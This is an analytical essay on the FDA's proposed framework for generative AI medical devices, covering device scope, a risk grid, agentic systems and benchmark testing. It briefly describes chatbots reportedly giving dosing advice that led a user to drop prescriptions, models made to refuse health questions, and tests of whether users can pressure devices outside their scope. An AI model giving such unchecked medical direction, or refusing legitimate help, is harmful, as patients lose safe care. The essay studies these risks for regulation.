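The first point follows because the law classifies products by their purpose. A list of approved asthma drugs for a doctor to consider serves the same purpose whether a language model or a simple database produced it. The Chamber does not explain its point about safeguards, but without that assurance a company might fear that adding a clinician's review would look like admitting its product is a device. The same principle also means that adding a safeguard would not by itself exempt a product from the law.

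The Consumer Technology Association (2025) is more concerned with making the boundary clear to companies than with where it falls. In its November 2025 letter, which predates the discussion paper, it asked the FDA to define key terms in "clear, testable terms" and to distinguish device software from decision support and from wellness or patient communication tools. It also asked the FDA to clarify which decision support it oversees and which belongs to the federal office for health information technology. AdvaMed (2025) says in a white paper that other federal bodies, including that office, oversee many products outside the FDA's remit. This point is fair for software inside a hospital's record system but weaker for a chatbot on someone's phone.

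The main weakness in this position is that companies can largely control what they appear to intend. Sandalow and colleagues found that some developers avoid explicit medical claims or present their products as wellness tools so that the FDA's rules will not apply, and that consumers may not realise the agency has not reviewed these products. The Chamber recognises this incentive elsewhere in its letter, where it warns that abrupt lines in the risk grid would lead manufacturers to design around the boundaries rather than the actual risk. The device threshold is more abrupt than any line in the grid, because the FDA's requirements apply only on one side of it. The Chamber could answer that Congress chose this threshold and that the FDA can already disregard a misleading label.

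### The case for bringing more products in

In January 2025, the American College of Radiology asked for a process to decide which documentation tools the FDA should regulate. In the autumn of 2026, provider groups made a related demand that technology companies be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

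Providers who want developers to answer for errors have a reason to favour a narrow reading of the decision support exclusion's fourth criterion, even if their comments are about devices. The FDA's device requirements cannot make a company responsible for a product that is not a device, and the exclusion assumes that a professional will check the software's work.

The best reply is that note-writing tools save clinicians time, a doctor can correct a draft before signing it, and reviewing every such tool would take staff the FDA may not have. Sandalow and colleagues report that the agency had about 2,500 fewer employees in September 2025 than in 2023, a fall of nearly 15%.

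The law also allows the health secretary to withdraw the exclusion from one decision support function without changing it for the others. To do so, the secretary must find that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, and issue a final order after notice and public comment. Hospitals' records of errors would be the most useful evidence for such an order.

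The argument for treating consumer chatbots as medical devices is based on harm to users. Lebanon 24 describes a lawsuit in San Francisco by a man who alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his prescriptions, before he was admitted to hospital with mental health problems. According to Lebanon 24, no court has yet tested these allegations, but a company that advertised those functions would be selling a medical device.

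States and courts have begun to act. Legal 500's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that in January 2026 families settled five lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. In May, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine brought an enforcement action.

Opponents of FDA regulation can cite these cases as proof that other laws already cover chatbots. They can also argue that a submission for a general chatbot would have to cover all of medicine, and that a developer might make its model refuse health questions instead. A person with chest pain would then get no prompt to call an ambulance. Both arguments have force, but lawsuits usually follow an injury, and state rules differ. Device law applies to each function separately, so the FDA could regulate only a narrow task, such as assessing urgent symptoms, and leave the rest alone.

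### Regulated and unregulated products that do the same job

Companies that go through FDA review also complain that general chatbots can answer the same questions without it. UpDoc had to submit test results for its insulin calculator and accept limits on later changes, but a patient can ask a general chatbot the same question about insulin, and its developer has done neither. Sandalow and colleagues report that some manufacturers have dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of authorisation. If patients cannot tell a reviewed product from an unreviewed one, a manufacturer gains little from paying for the review.

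The FDA could address this complaint by requiring more of the unregulated product or less of the regulated one. Either change would remove the unfairness and benefit a manufacturer, but requiring less of the regulated product would not make the chatbot's answer any safer for patients.

Authorisation brings a commercial advantage, since only the authorised product can lawfully advertise that it adjusts insulin. That should matter to hospitals and insurers, which, according to the Consumer Technology Association, hesitate over tools that lack standard proof of accuracy. It matters less to someone at home who already uses a chatbot and never reads an advertisement for either product. Unfair competition is therefore most plausible in the consumer market, where the chatbot's legal status is also least clear.

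The FDA could clarify some of this by publishing more examples, without new tests or a new risk grid. In its January guidance, the agency gives 32 examples of device functions, none of them a general chatbot, and promises more as decision support for patients evolves. An example about chest pain would require the agency to say how much a developer's disclaimer counts when the developer knows that people use the product for medical advice.

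## How should risk be graded, and what about devices that act on their own?

Once a generative AI function counts as a medical device, the FDA has to decide how much evidence to ask for. In the discussion paper, it considers using a grid with two axes. The horizontal axis shows what the function does and how independently it does it, and the vertical axis shows how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Risk rises from the lower left corner to the upper right, and the FDA suggests that the amount of testing, monitoring and control over changes could rise with it. A figure on page 6 of the paper, which Covington cites, specifies the axes, although a law firm wrote in a National Law Review alert that the paper does not.

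### The grid and the FDA's examples

Lenz lists the four levels of activity, which run from least to most independent:

1. Non-directive information tells the user something without pointing to a next step. A score for a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease belongs here.
2. Action-directing information steers the user towards a particular step, such as going to an emergency department.
3. In action under a clinician's supervision, the software takes the step itself while a professional oversees it.
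4. In fully autonomous action, the software takes the step and no professional oversees it.

The scale of consequences runs from limited to severe. Innolitics redrew the grid with the FDA's examples, several of which have the same level of activity but differ in how much harm an error could do.

| Activity | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Action-directing information | Using hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Going to an emergency department for chest pain; adjusting basal insulin |
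| Fully autonomous action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting a thrombolytic order set for a stroke |

Unnecessary hydrocortisone cream does little harm. Too much basal insulin, the long-acting kind, can lower blood sugar enough to cause seizures or death. A thrombolytic, which dissolves clots, can save a patient whose stroke comes from a blocked artery but kill one whose stroke comes from a bleed. An order set is the bundle of instructions hospital staff follow to begin treatment.

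The FDA's view is that software can be risky even if it only provides information. For example, it places software that advises someone about chest pain high on the grid, even though the software takes no action.

The grid's two axes can rank one function above another only if the first is at least as high on both. Chest-pain advice has worse consequences than a strep prescription, but software that writes the prescription acts more independently, so the axes alone do not show which function needs more evidence. Covington complained more broadly that the FDA does not describe how much scrutiny to expect in each part of the grid.

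It is also unclear which consequence a manufacturer should score. A wrong strep prescription usually wastes a course of antibiotics, but it could kill a patient with a serious penicillin allergy. If manufacturers scored the worst plausible outcome, almost every prescription would count as severe. The FDA rates strep as lower risk than stroke, so it seems to consider likelihood as well as severity.

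Innolitics tells manufacturers that their statement of intended use "now has to" cover both how independently a function acts and how bad a wrong answer would be. That overstates a paper that changes no policy, though a manufacturer that cannot rate its own product on both will probably struggle to defend it in review.

### When a conversation turns into advice

The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and judges it by the substance of the software's output. A manufacturer could not move a product down the grid by adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommendation, because the user would still receive the recommendation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees, but complains that this shows manufacturers only what does not make an output less directive. It wants positive criteria for telling the levels apart.

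The levels are harder to separate in a conversation, because one that starts with general information can end with the chatbot telling the patient what to do. The FDA would therefore assess a chatbot across the ways a conversation could realistically go.

Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes injects 20 units of basal insulin every night. She asks a chatbot what basal insulin does, and it gives her non-directive information, explaining that the drug holds down blood sugar overnight and between meals. She then asks why her sugar is high before breakfast, and the chatbot lists several common causes, including too low a dose. Next she enters her last three morning readings, 165, 172 and 168 mg/dL, and asks what people usually do about such numbers. It replies that clinicians often raise the dose by two units every three days until the morning reading falls below 130. The reply could come from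 a textbook, but she takes it as a plan for herself because she has just supplied her own readings. She asks whether that means 22 units tonight. The chatbot answers that this would fit the usual approach and that she should check with her doctor.

In its last answer, the chatbot directs a change in insulin dose, which is one of the FDA's high-consequence examples, and mentioning a doctor does not change that. If she had also woken at three that morning sweating and shaking, which can be signs of low blood sugar, more insulin could be dangerous, and the chatbot never asked about her nights. A tester who graded the answers one at a time might pass the first three, because each is accurate, and would see the failure only by reading the whole conversation.

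The manufacturer could have the chatbot stop at the third question and refer her to her clinic, which would keep the product lower on the grid. It could also accept the higher placement and produce the evidence, or copy UpDoc, whose insulin calculator uses dosing rules a clinician has set in advance.

Much depends on how likely a course of conversation must be to count as realistic. Users of a popular chatbot will eventually steer it almost anywhere, so a rule that covered every possible conversation would put every open-ended product near the top of the grid. But if one user in fifty went as far as this woman did, a rule that covered only typical conversations would miss her case. The FDA would probably need to state a minimum frequency and set it lower where the consequences are worse.

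### Sending everyone to hospital

The simplest way for a manufacturer to avoid missing emergencies is to have its product send everyone to hospital, but the FDA would count that as a failure too.

Suppose 1,000 people describe chest discomfort to a chatbot, and 50 of them need emergency care. If the chatbot sends all 1,000 to hospital, it misses none of the 50 and would get a perfect score on a test that counts only missed emergencies. But 950 people would make unnecessary visits, with the bills and tests that follow, and other patients would wait longer. Some of the 950 may also ignore the next warning.

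The Chamber agrees that the grid should reflect harm in both directions, but weighing one against the other is difficult. A second chatbot might spare 200 of these people a needless visit but miss one heart attack. It would do better than the first only if a missed heart attack is less than 200 times as bad as a needless visit. Someone has to decide how much worse it is, and manufacturers are not neutral, because a family may sue over a missed heart attack while few people would sue over a needless visit.

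### Patients and clinicians

The FDA writes that patient-facing functions "may present different considerations" from those that professionals use. Mondaq notes that the agency has drawn this distinction for decades. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is concerned that patients know less medicine and so may not recognise a wrong answer. Innolitics interprets the FDA's paper as saying that patient-facing functions may rank higher on the consequences axis.

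The Chamber objects to presuming that patient-facing tools are riskier. It compares a tool that gathers information for a patient to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. Patients use both, but only the second can affect treatment before a professional has seen the output. The Chamber therefore wants the consequences axis to reflect how an output leads to clinical action, including whether a person reviews the output, how qualified that person is and how urgent the decision is.

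The FDA is concerned that nobody qualified may be checking the output, and the Chamber's test also depends on who checks it, so they disagree less than it appears. They would differ mainly over intermediate cases, such as a tool whose output a doctor sees only after the patient has had a week to act on it. A presumption of higher risk would require the manufacturer to show that a real check exists. That seems fair, since the manufacturer designed the product and knows where the check is supposed to happen.

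However, both proposals make the adjustment on the consequences axis, which is an odd place for it. A patient's inability to spot an error makes harm more likely but no more severe. Too much insulin does the same damage whoever missed the mistake. Manufacturers already get credit for a clinician's supervision on the activity axis, so giving them credit for a reviewer on the consequences axis as well would let them count the same doctor twice.

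### Is the grid only the old risk method?

Device makers already grade risk by the probability and severity of harm, under the international standard ISO 14971. Lenz argues that the FDA's grid mirrors this standard because, as a function becomes more independent, oversight falls and an incorrect output becomes more likely to cause harm. Mondaq likens the grid to earlier two-axis schemes for software, and Covington likens it to a risk matrix in the FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug regulation.

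The resemblance to ISO 14971 is real but incomplete. The chance that a wrong output reaches a patient depends on two things:

*chance that an error gets through = how often the device is wrong × how often nobody catches it*

The activity axis is a proxy for only the second of these. At Nina Kottler's practice, for example, radiologists edited the AI drafts. Sending the drafts out unedited would have moved the tool along the activity axis, but switching to a newer model that made a tenth as many errors would not have.

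Leaving out the error rate makes sense if the grid is meant to decide how thoroughly to measure it, since nobody knows the rate at that stage. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer also judges whether the risk that remains after its precautions is acceptable, and it needs an estimate of how often things go wrong to do so. The grid could therefore come first and feed into the existing risk file. Lenz's point still matters in practice, because without instructions on how the grid and ISO 14971 fit together, manufacturers could end up grading the same hazard twice in different terms.

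### Should a place on the grid decide a device's class?

Covington also objects that the grid does not map onto Classes I, II and III. The Chamber thinks the grid should not map onto them. It wants to leave classes and routes to existing law, and warns against letting the grid become a "de facto new classification system." The FDA expects to keep applying its existing risk-based approach, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

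UpDoc's clearance suggests that a device's place on the grid can't simply be converted into a class. Adjusting insulin sits high on the grid, yet the FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, which is for low to moderate risk devices. Both judgements can be right. The FDA's insulin example describes what a function does before accounting for all the limits on it, whereas a device's class depends on whether the available controls are enough to make that type of device reasonably safe and effective, and UpDoc has strict dosing limits.

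The Chamber's fear is still reasonable, because much of the difference in cost between routes comes from the evidence they require. If the FDA expected a large clinical study for every function near the top of the grid, a manufacturer could go through the 510(k) process and still face much of the cost of premarket approval.

The Chamber wants objective criteria for placing a device in a category, but it also wants no abrupt lines between categories. These requests are hard to satisfy together because any clear criterion will put some similar products in different categories. The FDA could reduce the effect by keeping the difference in requirements between neighbouring levels small. The Chamber suggests something close to this when it asks for expectations to rise in proportion to risk and to take account of a product's safeguards, test results and monitoring.

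### The number of people exposed

Neither axis measures how many people use a product. If one conversation in 100,000 ended in serious harm, a product with 1,000 conversations a month would cause such harm about once in eight years, and one with five million would cause it about 50 times a month. A widely used model can also repeat the same error in thousands of places on the same day, while a careless doctor endangers only their own patients.

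The Chamber's refinements cover user reliance, human review and urgency but not the number of people exposed. Its members would have reason to oppose adding it, since more successful products would face more regulation. Better objections are that the benefits also grow with the number of users, that each patient's risk stays the same, and that a manufacturer cannot know before launch how many people will use its product. The number of users therefore works better as a guide to how closely the FDA should monitor a device after sale than as a third axis on a premarket grid. It would matter most for consumer chatbots, which can gain users far faster than tools sold to one hospital at a time.

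### When does human oversight count?

Only a clinician's supervision separates the third level of activity from the fourth, so the grid gives manufacturers a reason to add a clinician. "Supervision" could mean that a doctor approves each order before it goes out, watches a screen covering forty patients, or reviews a sample at the end of the week. The weekly review may find an error after the patient has already taken the drug. Mondaq says the FDA contrasts continuous supervision with full autonomy, which would seem to exclude the weekly review but leaves it unclear whether watching forty patients on one screen would count.

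A manufacturer could measure what the Chamber calls "meaningful human oversight" by planting known errors among a device's outputs and counting how many the reviewer catches during an ordinary shift. Kottler's worry about staying alert becomes more serious as models improve, because a reviewer who rarely sees an error has less reason to look hard for one. Reviewers can also overrule correct outputs. A manufacturer that wants credit for supervision should therefore have to show how well it works, just as it does for the model.

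Supervision also affects who is held responsible for mistakes. Vaidya reported that provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. If a doctor's approval lowers a product's place on the grid, the manufacturer has to prove less, and the doctor may be held responsible for the model's mistakes. Clinicians could reasonably refuse that arrangement unless they have the time and information to catch those mistakes.

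### Agentic systems

These problems become harder with agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps or use other software tools to reach a goal. According to Covington, the FDA says some of these systems may fall outside device regulation and others could be devices, depending on what they do. The agency does not propose separate rules for them, but it acknowledges that they may bring their own risks and asks whether they need additional evaluation and oversight.

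According to Innolitics' summary, the FDA has also suggested testing whether such a system keeps its plans within safe limits, recognises when a tool has gone wrong, and stops for a human before doing anything irreversible.

An AI agent might renew prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug that can be unsafe for people with failing kidneys. It would read the patient's record, look up the latest kidney test, check the dose, write the prescription and send it to the pharmacy. If the laboratory system returned a three-year-old result and the agent didn't notice the date, it could carry out every later step correctly and still send a dangerous prescription. A good agent would notice and stop. If it didn't, a pharmacist or doctor could catch the mistake at a checkpoint before the prescription went out, provided they could see the test date as well as the prescription.

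Longer tasks leave more room for error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, it will complete a five-step task correctly about 95% of the time and a twenty-step task about 82% of the time. Agents that check their own work can do better, but one bad input can spoil many steps at once. A manufacturer therefore cannot work out an agent's overall reliability from tests of individual steps.

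This affects where an agent belongs on the grid. Looking up a test result provides information without directing anyone, and checking a dose against that result is little different. If each step were graded separately, most of the metformin agent's work would land at the low end. The manufacturer should instead grade the task as a whole, for the same reason it should assess the whole insulin conversation.

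Human checkpoints work best when the action can wait, as a metformin renewal can. In a stroke, brain tissue dies during the delay, and nobody can take back a clot-dissolving drug once it has been given. The stroke decision therefore needs human review more than the renewal does, but that review is less likely to be careful. A partial solution is to let the agent prepare, such as by alerting the stroke team and requesting a brain scan, and leave the decision on the drug to a doctor.

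On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association proposed a different approach to autonomy in a framework for clinicians who use agentic AI. The framework is separate from the FDA's docket and is not binding. Its central principle, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." Under the framework, clinicians should ask what function the AI performs, what evidence shows that it can do so and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. They should then revisit the evidence and the permitted scope as results come in.

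The FDA's grid bases the evidence a device needs on how independently it acts, whereas the association would base a device's independence on the evidence for it. The two approaches are compatible, but the association's makes it easier to imagine one product moving through the levels. The metformin agent might begin by drafting renewals for a doctor to approve, then send routine ones itself once the doctor had found almost nothing to correct, and lose that permission if its errors increased. On the FDA's grid, sending renewals itself would move the agent from supervised to autonomous action, so the manufacturer would probably need either a new submission or a plan that the FDA had authorised in advance.

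The association would also assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A doctor with ten seconds to approve an order has formal authority but little ability to prevent harm, so most of the responsibility would shift to the manufacturer or hospital that designed the job that way. For now, Innolitics expects the FDA to be willing to clear an agentic device if its function is bounded and supervised, so the quality of that supervision will matter immediately for the first companies to apply.

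## Can a device be examined the way a doctor is?

The American Medical Association would let an AI agent take on more as evidence about it accumulates, much as a hospital does with a trainee doctor. The FDA is considering a related "competency-based approach" to deciding whether a generative AI device may go on sale. A manufacturer would first run structured tests on the device (benchmarking), then check it with real patient data or in realistic clinical settings (clinical confirmation).

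The approach loosely follows a doctor's career. Lenz highlights training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. In a passage Eglovitch quotes, the FDA says it takes inspiration from this only "at a high level" and would adapt the idea to the technical, practical and legal demands of device regulation.

### Why a sample of tests might be enough

Testers cannot try every conversation a chatbot might have. The FDA notes, in a passage quoted by Mondaq, that clinicians also "are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter." Examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and reasoning and infer the rest.

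The number of test cases limits what an examination can show about a device's failure rate. If a device fails in a proportion *p* of all cases, the chance that it gets through *n* randomly chosen cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So 300 faultless answers support a claim that the device fails in fewer than one case in 100, but a claim of fewer than one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 faultless answers.

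A written exam of a few hundred questions can't rule out rare, dangerous mistakes in either a doctor or a device. But a popular device advises far more people than one doctor, so its rare mistakes matter more. The device is also easier to examine, since a computer can run 30,000 questions through it overnight.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the device will handle in use. Getting such a sample is much harder than getting a large number of questions.

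### The papers behind the idea

Innolitics names three papers that the FDA cites, including one in *JAMA Health Forum* by Bakul Patel, who used to run the FDA's digital health centre and now works for Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard. Patel and Blumenthal argue that present device rules "are ill equipped" to evaluate generative AI in clinical practice, according to Craven (2026) in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*. They want oversight that resembles the training and certification of clinicians, with supervised practice, regular assessment and continuous learning. Google develops foundation models, so it has a stake in whatever replaces the present rules.

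In a 2026 *JAMA* paper, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose a licensing framework for autonomous clinical AI, meaning agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Their argument starts from the shortage of doctors in the United States. They think licensing is particularly important for systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out unsupervised, according to *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, a post from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute.

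Eric Bressman, a colleague of Bergman's at the institute, and his co-authors had argued for licensing in 2025. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes the problem they were addressing: device review suits a narrow tool from a single manufacturer, but several companies may contribute to a generative product, and nobody is clearly accountable for it.

Oscar Freyer and colleagues argued in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) that device rules assume a narrow, fixed purpose, which an agent doesn't have. They considered several remedies, including voluntary alternative routes to market and a system in which an agent gains autonomy in steps as it is shown to perform well.

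The three papers are policy arguments, and none is an experiment showing that devices which pass such exams go on to serve patients well. Bergman and Freyer were mainly concerned with systems that act on their own, while the FDA would apply the approach to generative AI devices in general, including those that only answer questions. Exams are the easiest part of a doctor's training to copy, but medicine relies at least as much on years of supervised practice. How well the FDA's version works will therefore depend heavily on the quality of its tests and on how much supervised use it asks for afterwards.

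### How benchmarking would work

The law firm WSGR explains that the FDA uses "benchmarking" to mean measuring performance at one point in time with well-defined, published and reusable tests and datasets. The agency might also accept tests that a manufacturer writes for its own device.

The manufacturer first sets up the product exactly as it intends to sell it, because the FDA wants to test the finished device. A good score for the foundation model alone would probably be weak evidence, because anything the manufacturer adds can change the result. A model that gives current blood pressure advice on its own may give outdated advice if the manufacturer has connected it to a library with nothing published after 2019.

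The manufacturer then chooses tests based on the device's intended use and risk. The FDA lists ten elements to choose from, and Innolitics reports what the agency wants to examine under each.

| Group | Element | What a tester would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | S.1 Recognising emergencies and escalating | How soon the device spots danger as a conversation develops, and whether it raises false alarms |
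| Safety | S.2 Staying within scope | Whether users can trick or pressure it into other tasks, and whether it refuses legitimate ones |
| Safety | S.3 Calibration and deferral | False confidence where the evidence is contested or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | E.2 Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and no rush to a diagnosis |
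| Clinical proficiency | E.3 Calculation and measurement | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | E.4 Communication | Clear language, empathy, no coercion, no encouragement to over-rely on the device |
| Generalisability | R.1 Robustness | Whether answers hold up when the tester repeats, rewords or reorders a question |
| Generalisability | R.2 Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
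| Agentic conduct | A.1 Agentic competencies | Safe planning, and stopping for a human where necessary |

Three invented items show what such tests might contain. In S.1, a simulated 58-year-old woman tells a chatbot she has had indigestion since yesterday. Two messages later she mentions that her jaw aches and that she broke into a sweat on the stairs. To pass, the chatbot must tell her in its next reply to call an ambulance. It must also avoid sending to hospital a 24-year-old man who has spent a day lifting boxes and whose ribs hurt only when he presses on them.

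In E.3, a parent asks how much amoxicillin to give a 44-pound child. The prescription is for 45 mg per kilogram a day, split into two doses, and the medicine contains 400 mg in every 5 ml. The child weighs about 20 kg, so each dose is 450 mg, or roughly 5.6 ml. A device that mistook pounds for kilograms would recommend about 12.4 ml. In another version, the parent types 440 pounds by accident, and the device should question the number.

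For R.1, the tester words the amoxicillin question in ten ways and asks each version ten times. A device can get 97 of the 100 answers right and still be unreliable for some parents. If all three mistakes come from the version that gives the weight last, the device gets that wording wrong three times in ten, and every parent who writes that way faces the same risk.

The manufacturer has to fix its methods and pass marks before it runs the tests. Otherwise it could try twenty versions of its prompt and report the best score, or lower the pass mark once it knew the result. The scoring rules should follow clinical guidelines or have the backing of experts. A separate pass mark for each element would also make sense, because a device that scored 99% on nine elements and 60% on recognising emergencies would still average 95%.

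### Language models as judges

Someone then has to grade the answers. If a manufacturer runs 2,000 test conversations five times each, and a doctor needs five minutes to grade each run, the grading takes more than 800 hours. The FDA wants the graders to be independent of the device's manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. It says this would still apply "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM." Innolitics takes this to mean that a language model may do the grading if it is independent and qualified.

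Since 2024, the consultancy Innolitics has wanted the FDA to accept reports graded by a model. It suggests that experts grade perhaps 1,000 of 10,000 reports and that a model trained on their verdicts grade the rest. In its own scheme, engineers and radiologists audit the model, a second model checks the first, and the acceptance rate must exceed 95%. Innolitics builds such grading systems for clients, so it would profit if the FDA agreed.

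Some evidence suggests that a model can do the grading. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) consists of 5,000 health conversations with scoring rules written by 262 doctors. OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 as the grader and found that its grades matched doctors' grades about as closely as doctors' grades matched one another. Under the FDA's principle, however, GPT-4.1 could not grade a device built on an OpenAI model.

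A high rate of agreement can also mislead. If a device gets 2% of its answers wrong, a judge that passed every answer would agree with the doctors 98% of the time and catch no errors. The manufacturer should therefore report how many known errors the judge catches and, separately, how many good answers it wrongly fails. Because there are so few errors, the manufacturer may have to add some deliberately to test the judge.

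A judge and a device from different companies may both have learned the same out-of-date advice, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Doctors would therefore still have to grade a sample, chosen to include cases on which medical opinion has recently changed.

### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

Exams work for doctors partly because people who have difficult skills usually have the easier ones too. Someone who can explain why a drug is unsafe for patients with failing kidneys can almost certainly tell pounds from kilograms, and will give the same answer if a patient rewords the question. So examiners test the difficult skills and assume the easier ones. That assumption is unsafe for a language model, which may answer the kidney question well but confuse pounds with kilograms.

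The FDA's list allows for some of this. R.1 and S.2 would involve something like asking a device the same question many times and urging it to work outside its specialty, which medical boards don't do with candidates. Suzanne Levy Friedman, the lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that with generative models "we're moving past a place where you can really see completely under the hood," which is a reason to test behaviour this widely. The remaining danger is that nobody will think to list some abilities because everyone takes them for granted in people.

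The comparison also leaves out the user. A medical exam tests the person who will question the patient, and doctors learn to ask about what patients forget to mention. A device for the public has to work with whatever a worried person types, and that person has to understand the reply and act on it.

### Test scores and results in use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford trial that measured how much the user matters. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group,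 any source they liked.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important details when they described the problem. Others received a correct suggestion from the model but didn't include it in their answer. Neither standard medical exam questions nor tests in which another language model played the patient predicted these results.

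All three models are old, none was sold as a medical device, and the participants were acting out someone else's illness. A current model may produce better questions and clearer explanations, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to today's products. The finding about simulated patients deserves more attention because, WSGR reports, the FDA thinks virtual patient avatars could support automated testing, though it asks how manufacturers should allow for differences between synthetic and real data. If simulated patients volunteer more than real ones do, a device could pass E.2 and still miss important information when real patients use it at home. A manufacturer could check for this by running the same scenarios with simulated patients and with a few hundred members of the public.

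GPT-4o did better when clinicians used it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool built on that model at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool ran in the background during a visit and warned the clinician when a decision looked mistaken. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of records from the study's 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run the study. Fewer errors in the records do not prove that patients recovered better.

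The two studies used different tasks, so they don't show how much of the contrast comes from the users' training and how much from the tool's design. But they support the FDA in testing the finished device, because GPT-4o's one set of exam scores could not have predicted both results.

### Leaked, easy and unrepresentative tests

Even a test of the right product can give a false result if its questions are bad. According to Innolitics, the FDA names contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness as weaknesses of public benchmarks.

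Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions. Developers train foundation models on so much text that this can happen by accident, and the model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. A tester can check for contamination by changing details in published questions, such as the child's weight in the amoxicillin case, and seeing whether the score drops.

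Contamination is awkward for the FDA because the agency wants benchmarks to be published and reusable, and published questions are the most likely to end up in a model's training data. Keeping the questions secret helps, but many devices send each question to a foundation model on another company's servers, so that company would receive the test. A contract could forbid the company from keeping the questions, and whoever maintains the test could replace some of them every year.

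A benchmark is saturated when most products score close to full marks. On a 500-question test, a device that scores 99% makes five mistakes and one that scores 98% makes ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Saturation is a greater problem for a hospital choosing between products than for the FDA, which mainly needs to know whether each one is good enough. It matters to the FDA if the test is so easy that dangerous products also pass.

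An unrepresentative test is harder to detect because the score can look excellent. If 5% of the test cases involve patients with limited English, and a device fails 30% of those and 1% of the others, its overall score is about 97.5%. In a clinic where half the patients have limited English, the same device would fail more than 15% of the time. R.2 is meant to expose differences between groups, but it can do so only if the test includes enough patients from each group to measure its failure rate separately. With 20 patients in a group, a device that failed one in ten would still have a 12% chance of a perfect score.

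### Who should write the tests, and who should hold them?

In its letter to the docket, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rigorous, scalable testing but objects to the FDA's term "competency" out of concern that it implies a general, human-like competence. It wants manufacturers to test the specific tasks a device has to perform, such as gathering information from a patient, identifying treatment options and recognising when to escalate. It also wants them to report where the device is reliable, where it isn't and what uncertainties remain.

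The Chamber has a point about the word, because a company could advertise that its product had passed the FDA's competency exam, and patients might reasonably conclude that it was as good as a doctor. The two sides are close in substance, since the Chamber's tasks correspond to elements such as E.2 and S.1, and the FDA would also fit the tests to the intended use. They could disagree about S.2, because a manufacturer that tested only the tasks it had named would not find out how its insulin calculator responds to a question about chest pain.

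Innolitics, which announced in August that it would file a comment, endorses the approach. It is most interested in shared tests, because reviewers could compare scores across products if every manufacturer used the same one. It likens this to the public leaderboards that already rank language models on mathematics, science and coding. A shared test might also give hospitals and insurers the standard proof of accuracy that the Consumer Technology Association says they lack. But it would have to be general enough for many products, which would conflict with the Chamber's preference for task-specific tests.

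The commenters also differ on who should set the standards and evaluate the devices. The Chamber wants the FDA to develop the standards with industry and standards bodies. According to Vaidya, provider groups told the agency that the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. In January 2025, the American College of Radiology asked the FDA for standard benchmarks, and AdvaMed opposed outside laboratories that might duplicate the agency's work.

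WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold secret datasets, run or assess part of the testing, provide expert graders or develop standards. The agency points to two existing FDA programmes as possible models. One accredits testing laboratories, and the other qualifies tools, such as test methods, that many manufacturers can use.

Much of the disagreement eases if one group sets the standards and another holds the test questions. Manufacturers know how their products fail and hospitals know what their patients ask, so both should help decide what the tests cover and what counts as a pass, and they can do so publicly. An organization that sells neither devices nor foundation models should hold the questions. Similarly, medical schools teach the syllabus but do not control the national licensing exam.

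Under this arrangement, a manufacturer could still pay for the tests, run them and take responsibility for the results, as the provider groups want, while independent graders mark the answers. Hospitals would need some role in writing the tests, because a secret test written without them would soon stop reflecting their patients. AdvaMed's objection about duplication would remain, but it would be weaker if the FDA accepted an outside laboratory's results than if it re-examined the tests the laboratory had repeated.

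### Is it only verification under another name?

Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the discussion paper acknowledges generative AI as "a totally different beast." Lenz, by contrast, sees the proposed tests as the familiar verification (checking that a product meets its specification) and validation (checking that it meets its users' needs).

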